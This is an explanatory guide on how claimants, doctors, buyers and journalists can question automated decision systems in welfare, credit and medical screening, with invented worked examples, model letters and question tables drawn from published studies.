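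An office can test its reviewers by slipping files with deliberately wrong recommendations into their normal work, counting how many they catch, and stopping the wrong ones before they affect anyone. A reviewer who catches 5 of 50 isn't a safeguard, even if her job is to be one. Having reviewers decide before they see the tool's output should also help, but it would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

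### Appeals that can change the result

An appeal, unlike routine review, lets the claimant add her own facts and arguments. It can correct the decision in her case even if nobody learns why the tool went wrong. For that, the person hearing the appeal needs time to look at the evidence afresh and the authority to reverse the decision.

The main weakness is that few people appeal. Of the 260 refused claimants with the rare illness, 80 should have received the benefit. Suppose one in ten appeals, regardless of whether the refusal was right, and the appeal officer corrects half of the mistakes she sees. Eight of the 80 appeal, four win, and 76 wrongful refusals stand. The office could then announce that it had overturned only 1.5% of its refusals in this group, which would make its decisions seem very accurate even though 31% of those refusals were wrong.

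Some people give up before there is a decision to appeal. In Houston, the union's president identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or took another post without going through termination proceedings, which would have given them the right to a hearing and to cross-examine witnesses.

An office can make better use of the appeals it does receive by treating each successful one as a sign that similar refusals may also be wrong. If it reverses a refusal because the tool misread the symptoms of the rare illness, it should reopen the other 259 refusals without waiting for those claimants to appeal.

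### Not using the system

If the office can't show that the tool works for a group, reproduce its results or offer a real appeal, claimants can reasonably demand that it stop using the tool. Stopping would end the tool's errors, but whatever replaces it would also make errors. For example, caseworkers deciding without the tool might be wrong about 12% of people with the rare illness and 8% of everyone else.

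| | Errors, rare illness | Errors, everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for all claims | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Caseworkers for all claims | 60 | 760 | 820 |
| Caseworkers for the rare illness, tool for the rest | 60 | 400 | 460 |

Abandoning the tool would prevent 40 errors in the small group but cause 360 more among other claimants. Withdrawing it only for the small group, where it performs badly, would result in the fewest errors. That is easy to defend when the group is people with a particular illness, which an office can identify from the claim. If the groups differ by race or sex, separate procedures could themselves be unlawful, so the office might have to repair the tool or drop it for everyone.

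Comparing the tool with caseworkers requires knowing how often caseworkers are wrong, which many organisations have never measured. An office without that figure can't claim that its tool is an improvement. It also shouldn't leave the claimant to prove that the tool is worse, since the office holds the records and chose to introduce the tool.

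## What should a non-expert ask about a system in use?

A welfare office may have error rates, test results and appeal records for its AI tool but not volunteer them, so claimants, doctors and councillors have to ask. Two studies give some idea of what people ask when they can, and what they tend to leave out.

### What people want to know

For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 people at IBM who designed AI products, mostly tools for analysis or decision support. The researchers first listed questions that existing explanation methods could answer, such as why the system gave a prediction and what would have to change for it to give a different one. They added questions about training data, output and performance. The designers then said which of these questions their users asked.

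The interviews contained 170 questions from users, and the list covered 124 of them. Many of the others were about things no explanation method computes, such as what a term means, how the system changes over time and what results other people have had with it. The researchers added these to the list and called it a question bank. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, a 2021 follow-up, used such questions to design a tool that predicts harmful events in healthcare.

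Designers often ranked "why this result?" near the top and said that users mostly asked it when a result surprised them. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users need to know why a delivery is likely to be late to decide what to do next. They can do nothing about bad weather, but a phone call might be enough to fix a smaller problem.

Questions about accuracy repeatedly ranked near the bottom. The designers thought that lay users would struggle to interpret a percentage, and that it might not match their own experience. They preferred to say whether the system was good enough for a particular purpose and which mistakes it made. Questions about what would have changed the result also ranked low, with only three examples from users. This fits poorly with the EU Court of Justice's suggestion of this kind of explanation, but few products offered it at the time, and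 people seldom ask for something they haven't seen. The designers were also answering on behalf of their users, and a person refused a loan might well have ranked the questions differently.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied 24 people who knew little about AI but could be affected by it. Half, including job-seekers and employment counsellors, considered a tool that predicts a job-seeker's chances of finding work, based on one that Austria's employment agency had developed but never used. The other half, mostly retired people and care workers, considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors how older people move, sleep and eat.

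Each participant questioned a researcher for 15 minutes, then for another 15 minutes using a shortened version of the IBM question bank, and then voted on whether to adopt the system.

| Subject | Questions asked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works and fails | 187 | What kind of mistakes does it make? |
| How people would use it | 89 | What are the options for correction? |
| Its purpose and background | 69 | Why does the agency want it? |
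| Its data | 43 | Where do the data come from? |

Participants asked about errors and limitations even without the question bank, but they asked most of their questions about data only after seeing the bank. Only two of the 388 questions were about misuse. What participants asked also depended on the system. They asked if they could shower with the wristband, while for the employment tool they asked about the agency's motives and the effect on conversations between counsellors and job-seekers.

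One of the most productive questions needed no technical knowledge. A counsellor asked what the employment tool's "regional labour market" input meant. The researcher said it was meant to show how many jobs were available but also stood in for where a person lived, which the counsellor found discriminatory.

Eleven of the twelve people who considered the wristband voted for it. Five people voted for the employment tool, six voted against it, and one abstained. Nine participants became more confident in their decision, but six felt they understood the system less well than at the start, some because they had noticed how much they didn't know. Some participants asked the researcher how to vote. A list of questions seems to help people notice what they would have missed, but they may still need someone they trust to help interpret the answers.

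### How to recognise an evasive answer

The four sets of questions below are based on these studies and on the weaknesses of explanations, tests and human review. Nobody needs to ask all of them.

A useful check on any answer is whether an organisation with a bad system could truthfully give the same one. "We take fairness very seriously" fails this check, but "We compared refusal rates for men and women in March, and here are the figures" passes because someone could show it to be false. "We don't know" is also a good answer if it's true, because the person who asked learns what nobody has checked.

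### Questions for the person a decision is about

| Question | What it finds out | A good answer contains | An evasive answer | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system decide, and what did a person decide? | Who can give reasons, and which rights apply | The system's output, and what the employee looked at besides it | "A human is always involved." | Did she open my file before you refused me? |
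| Which data about me did you use? | Mistakes in the file | Each entry, with its source and date | "Information from you and our partners." | Who are the partners, and what did they send? |
| What would have changed the result? | Whether to dispute the decision, wait or go elsewhere | A specific change that someone tested on the system | "A stronger financial profile." | How much stronger, and would that alone be enough? |
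| How did you produce this explanation, and who checked it? | How far to rely on it | The method, or the employee's own reasons, and the check | "Our AI is fully explainable." | Did you run my case again without the reason you gave? |
| Who can overrule the decision? | Whether an appeal is worth the effort | A named person or department, a deadline, and the evidence that would matter | "Please contact customer service." | Can that person change the result? |

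A non-expert with time for only one question should probably ask about her data. She can check the answer against her own records, and the organisation can correct a wrong entry without anyone understanding the model. People are least likely to think of asking about the explanation. That question matters most when the reasons come as a chart or as text from a language model.

*The explanation dialogues*, a 2025 study of how experts judge explanations under the GDPR, includes among its criteria whether an explanation helps people exercise their rights. A non-expert can apply this criterion by asking whether she now knows what to do next.

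### A refused applicant's letter

*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025) is a consumer manual by Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, written for Austria's social ministry. Consumers can use its model letter to ask what the AI system contributed, which data and criteria mattered, how much weight they had and whether a person reviewed the result. The letter doesn't include questions about what would have changed the result or how the organisation produced the explanation. The manual predates the dispute over when Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply, but its advice to claim under the GDPR at the same time is still sound.

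The letters below are invented. The first adds the missing questions.

> On 9 September you refused my application for a loan of €8,000. I would like answers to the following questions under Article 15 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act. What did your system decide, and what did an employee decide? Which data about me did you use, and where did each entry come from? What were the main reasons for the refusal, and what would have changed the result? How did you produce your explanation, and who checked it? Who can review the decision, and what should I send them? Please reply within one month.

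The bank replies:

> A modern scoring system assessed your application under human supervision. The system uses factors including your income, existing commitments and payment history. The score strongly influenced the decision. We cannot give further details because they are business secrets. A stronger financial profile may improve your chances in future.

The bank could send this letter to everyone it refuses. "Under human supervision" might mean that an employee read her file or that a manager looks at the monthly totals. The phrase "to a high degree" could come directly from the centre's companion manual for businesses, also called *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025). The manual's model reply lets the company choose between high, medium and low. It also has spaces for the applicant's data, the system's output and the weight of each criterion, all of which the bank left out.

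If she sends the same five questions again, she may get the same answer. Narrower ones are harder to avoid:

> Did an employee open my application before you refused it? What was my score, and what score did I need? Which entries about my payment history did you use, and who supplied them? Please rerun my application once for each factor you name, changing only that factor, and tell me the results. If you consider any of this secret, please submit it to the data protection authority, which can decide what I may see.

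This time the bank writes:

> No employee opened your application before we refused it. You scored 62 points, and we lend only at 70 or above. We used your net income of €1,900 a month, your loan payments of €640 a month, and an unpaid bill of €180 from March 2024, which a credit agency reported to us. On 2 October our credit department ran your application again on the same version of the system. You would have scored 66 with an income €200 higher, 65 with payments €100 lower, and 74 without the unpaid bill. If you think an entry is wrong, you can send proof to the credit department, which can change the decision.

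She paid the bill in April 2024 and has the receipt, so the dispute is now over €180, which any clerk can understand. But "without the unpaid bill" could mean that the bank deleted the entry or that it marked the bill as paid. This matters because some scoring systems, including the one SCHUFA introduced in 2026, deduct points for a problem even after it is resolved. She should ask the agency to correct the entry, and ask the bank for the score with the bill marked as paid.

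The reply also doesn't show whether her postcode counted, because the bank tested only the factors it had named. She can ask the bank to run the system again with a different postcode. If the score changes, she has evidence that her postcode mattered, but an unchanged score wouldn't show that the bank treats everyone else alike.

### What happens to such letters in practice

Many people who request their data never get a proper reply. The privacy campaign group noyb analysed 121 requests for personal data connected with its cases since 2018 (*Digital Omnibus reality check*, 2026). It found that 16.5% received a satisfactory answer, 53.7% an incomplete one, and almost 30% none. These figures probably don't describe the average bank, because noyb brings complaints against companies it suspects of breaking the law, and many of these were large technology companies. But its clients also had more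 help with follow-up letters than most people do, which may have improved their results.

An answer can also be untrue. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit agency that claimed to hold no specific scoring data on a complainant. The court case revealed that the agency had given companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good creditworthiness. An applicant who is told that no score exists should therefore ask the company that turned her down what it received and from whom.

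Persisting with a request for an explanation sometimes works. In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found that an automated credit rating that had kept a customer from getting an energy contract was unlawful, and it ordered the credit agency and the energy company to explain their decisions comprehensibly (noyb, 2025). Hamburg's authority fined a company €492,000 after it failed to adequately explain automated credit decisions to customers who asked, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025).

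People can also ask together. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* mentions that noyb coordinated requests by 2,440 people about credit scoring. Each person can use the reply to check her own file, and comparing a few thousand replies could also show whether an agency treats people at some addresses or in some age groups worse than others.

### Questions for a professional user

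Doctors and caseworkers need to know what to do with an output in the next few minutes. They also work with other people. A doctor in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) wanted to know who else was making medical decisions, to avoid counteracting their work.

| Question | What it finds out | A good answer contains | An evasive answer | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When should I not use it? | Where the testing stops | Named kinds of patient, case or equipment | "Always use your professional judgement." | Which cases did it get wrong most often? |
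| What does this number mean? | Whether 80% is a risk, a ranking or something else | What happened to past cases with the same number | "The AI is 80% confident." | Of 100 patients here who scored 80%, how many were ill? |
| What did the system not see? | What she knows that could change the result | A list of inputs, with the date of the latest | "It analyses the full record." | Did it have this morning's blood test? |
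| Who else has acted on this output? | Whether colleagues are relying on one another to check it | Names, and what each of them did | "The whole team can see it." | Has anyone examined the patient, or only read the score? |
| What happens if I overrule it? | Whether disagreement costs her time, and whether anyone learns from it | A short way to record reasons, and someone who reads them | "You are always free to disagree." | What changed after last month's overrides? |

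The question about the number is worth asking more than once. An IBM designer called a 67% confidence score a stupid and hard-to-use metric because nobody talks like that. The score becomes useful once someone has compared it with results. If 40 of every 100 patients who scored 80% turned out to be ill, a doctor can read a score of 80% as about a 40% chance of illness.

### Questions for a buyer or board member

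A buyer can ask for things that an applicant can't, because the seller wants the contract. She has to ask before she signs, since she loses most of that advantage afterwards.

| Question | What it finds out | A good answer contains | An evasive answer | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did you test it on people like ours? | Whether the results will carry over | The number of people in each relevant group, and the results for each | "We validated it on diverse populations." | How many were over 75, and how many of those did it get wrong? |
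| How often is it wrong, and who finds out? | The cost of each kind of mistake, and whether anyone will notice it | Wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately, and a way to trace them later | "It is 95% accurate." | Who checks the people it turned away? |
| What does it do better than a simple rule? | Whether the buyer needs an opaque model at all | A comparison with several readable models on the same data | "Simple models can't capture this complexity." | Can we see the results of the best one you tried? |
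| How did you check the explanations? | Whether they describe the model, and whether they help staff | A test of each, including cases where the system was wrong | "Users love them." | Did staff catch more errors with them than without? |
| Can we test it on our own cases, now and after every update? | Whether the buyer can check the other answers | Access before signing, and notice of changes | "Our onboarding team will support you." | Will you put that in the contract? |

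### A hospital questions a seller

Suppose a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year is considering a system that reads breast scans. The seller says that the system is 95% accurate and that its heat maps show radiologists why it flagged a scan. The figures in this example are invented too.

A board member with no technical training asks how many cancers the system misses and how many healthy women it flags. The seller says that it finds 90% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy women. If 60 of the 10,000 women have cancer, the hospital can expect this:

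| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Women without cancer | 497 | 9,443 | 9,940 |

The system would be correct for 95% of the women, as the seller said, but a program that cleared everyone would be correct for 99.4% and never find a cancer. The board needs to discuss the 6 missed cancers and the 497 false alarms, and compare both with its radiologists' current results.

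She then asks how the seller tested the system on women like the hospital's patients, many of whom have dense breast tissue, which makes cancers harder to see. The seller replies that the test covered three continents. That doesn't answer her question, so she asks how many of the cancers in the test were in women with dense tissue and how many of those the system found. The seller checks and says the system found 11 of 14. That is 79%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 52% and 92%. This is a good answer, even though it shows that nobody yet knows how well the system works for many of the hospital's patients.

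The board member asks how the company checked the heat maps, and the seller says that nine out of ten radiologists found them helpful. This measures only what radiologists think of the maps, so the board member asks whether radiologists with the maps noticed more of the system's mistakes than radiologists without them. The company hasn't tested this. The hospital may still want the maps, but it shouldn't count them as a safeguard or pay extra for them.

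Finally, she asks to try the system on the hospital's own scans. The seller offers access only after the contract is signed. This is common, at least in local government. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) found that cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a seller's paywall. One city that was struggling to reach its seller discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

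The hospital insists on a test first. It gives the seller the scans of all 300 women from the past five years who turned out to have cancer, and a few thousand scans from women who stayed healthy. The 300 must include women whose scans radiologists had cleared but who were diagnosed later. Otherwise the test would mainly show whether the system finds the cancers radiologists already find.

This test can't show how radiologists will behave once they have the system, so the hospital also asks for a trial period that it can end without a penalty. The contract also requires the seller to announce every update, so that the hospital can run the same scans again, and to supply the system's past results on request. Those results are needed because a missed cancer may be discovered two years later at another hospital, and someone has to be able to trace it back to the scan that the system cleared.

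### Questions for a journalist or elected overseer

| Question | What it finds out | A good answer contains | An evasive answer | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the system for, and how many decisions does it affect? | The aim, and the scale of any harm | The stated goal, the number of people a year, and the consequences for them | "It supports our staff." | What happens to someone with a high score that would not happen otherwise? |
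| How often do staff overrule it? | Whether people really decide | Rates for refusals and approvals separately, over time | "Staff have the final say." | How many deliberately wrong recommendations did they catch? |
| How often are its refusals wrong, and for whom? | Who bears the errors | A sample of refusals that someone decided afresh, with results by group | "Very few people appeal." | Has anyone looked at the people who did not appeal? |
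| Who has checked it, apart from those who built, sold or run it? | How independent the evidence is | The auditor, who paid her, what she could see, and the full report | "It has passed a rigorous review." | Can we publish the report? |
| What would make you stop using it? | Whether anyone has set a limit | A figure or event, and a person with the authority to act | "We monitor performance continuously." | Has it ever come close to that limit? |

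A single override rate can mislead. Suppose a welfare tool recommends approving 1,000 claims and refusing another 1,000. Staff overrule 150 of the approvals and 20 of the refusals, for an overall rate of 8.5%. The human check then mostly denies benefits to people the tool would have paid. That could be right if the tool approves too many claims, but someone who saw only the 8.5% might take it as a healthy sign of independence and not know to ask.

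An agency may be unable to answer because it never had the information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites Brauneis and Goodman's study of public records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that the agencies consistently lacked basic facts about their own systems, such as the training data or the inputs behind a decision. For a journalist, this lack of information is newsworthy in itself. A councillor can ask why the agency signed a contract that didn't provide it.

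### How the published guides compare

Several organisations have published lists of questions. Of three recent ones, the Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (July 2026) is the most practical for a small buyer. It has 46 questions under nine headings, from risks to what happens when the contract ends. For each heading, it describes what to look for in the answers and what to get in writing. For example, it tells buyers to look for evidence of testing and warns against "trust us" responses. It suggests choosing the questions that matter most for the intended use.

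Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* is for public bodies and groups its questions by team and purchasing stage. Most are for the buyer's own staff, such as whether they know what "good enough" performance would look like and whether a rule-based system might do as well as generative AI. These are good questions to answer before meeting a seller, because otherwise the seller will answer them for the buyer. The guide gives no examples of good or bad answers, and it is most relevant to custom-built systems.

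Of the three, the Austrian manuals have the narrowest purpose, a consumer's legal claim to an explanation, but only they include model letters for both consumers and companies. The consumer manual also explains when a company can refuse and where to complain.

None of these guides includes a question about how often people overrule the system or how the seller checked that the explanations are faithful. A buyer could get reassuring answers to all 46 Australian questions and still end up with heat maps that would look the same for an untrained network.

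People using a list of questions must also decide which answers are acceptable. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), a study of Canada's directive on automated decisions and a World Economic Forum guide, points out that such checklists require value judgements that amount to policy. One such judgement is whether detecting 54 cancers justifies 497 false alarms, and a procurement officer shouldn't make it alone.

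### Do such lists change anything?

The best evidence comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public-sector organisations. It publishes a form with 23 open questions for sellers of AI systems, and hundreds of sellers have used it. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from sellers and ten from public bodies.

Many of the answers lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need, and officials often found them hard to interpret. Public bodies wanted to use the forms to assess risk, but sellers often treated them as marketing or as a chore with little at stake. Sellers also had reason to be vague, because the coalition keeps completed forms in a public registry, where a frank answer could help a competitor or a lawyer. The coalition mainly checked that the forms were complete rather than accurate.

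The forms were more useful for starting a conversation. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining them with live discussion, tests and outside evaluation. This fits the invented hospital example, where nearly every useful fact came from the second question. The interviewees came from organisations already interested in the subject, so other sellers might give even less complete answers.

The study didn't compare purchases made with and without the form, and no one seems to have made that comparison for any of the published guides. So we don't know whether asking these questions leads buyers to reject bad systems or helps applicants overturn wrong decisions. A city could find out fairly cheaply by using a list for a random half of its purchases and comparing how many contracts it changed, refused or later regretted in each half.

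Part of the weakness is that people have to rely on the organisation's own account. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes that people should have a right to test a system's decision as well as hear about it. An applicant who scored 0.73 and needed 0.80 could find out exactly which changes would have raised her score enough, without seeing the model. In high-risk areas, a licensed representative would run the tests for her. The applicant with the €180 bill had to trust the bank to rerun her file and report the results honestly, but under this proposal her representative could have rerun it and told her the results.
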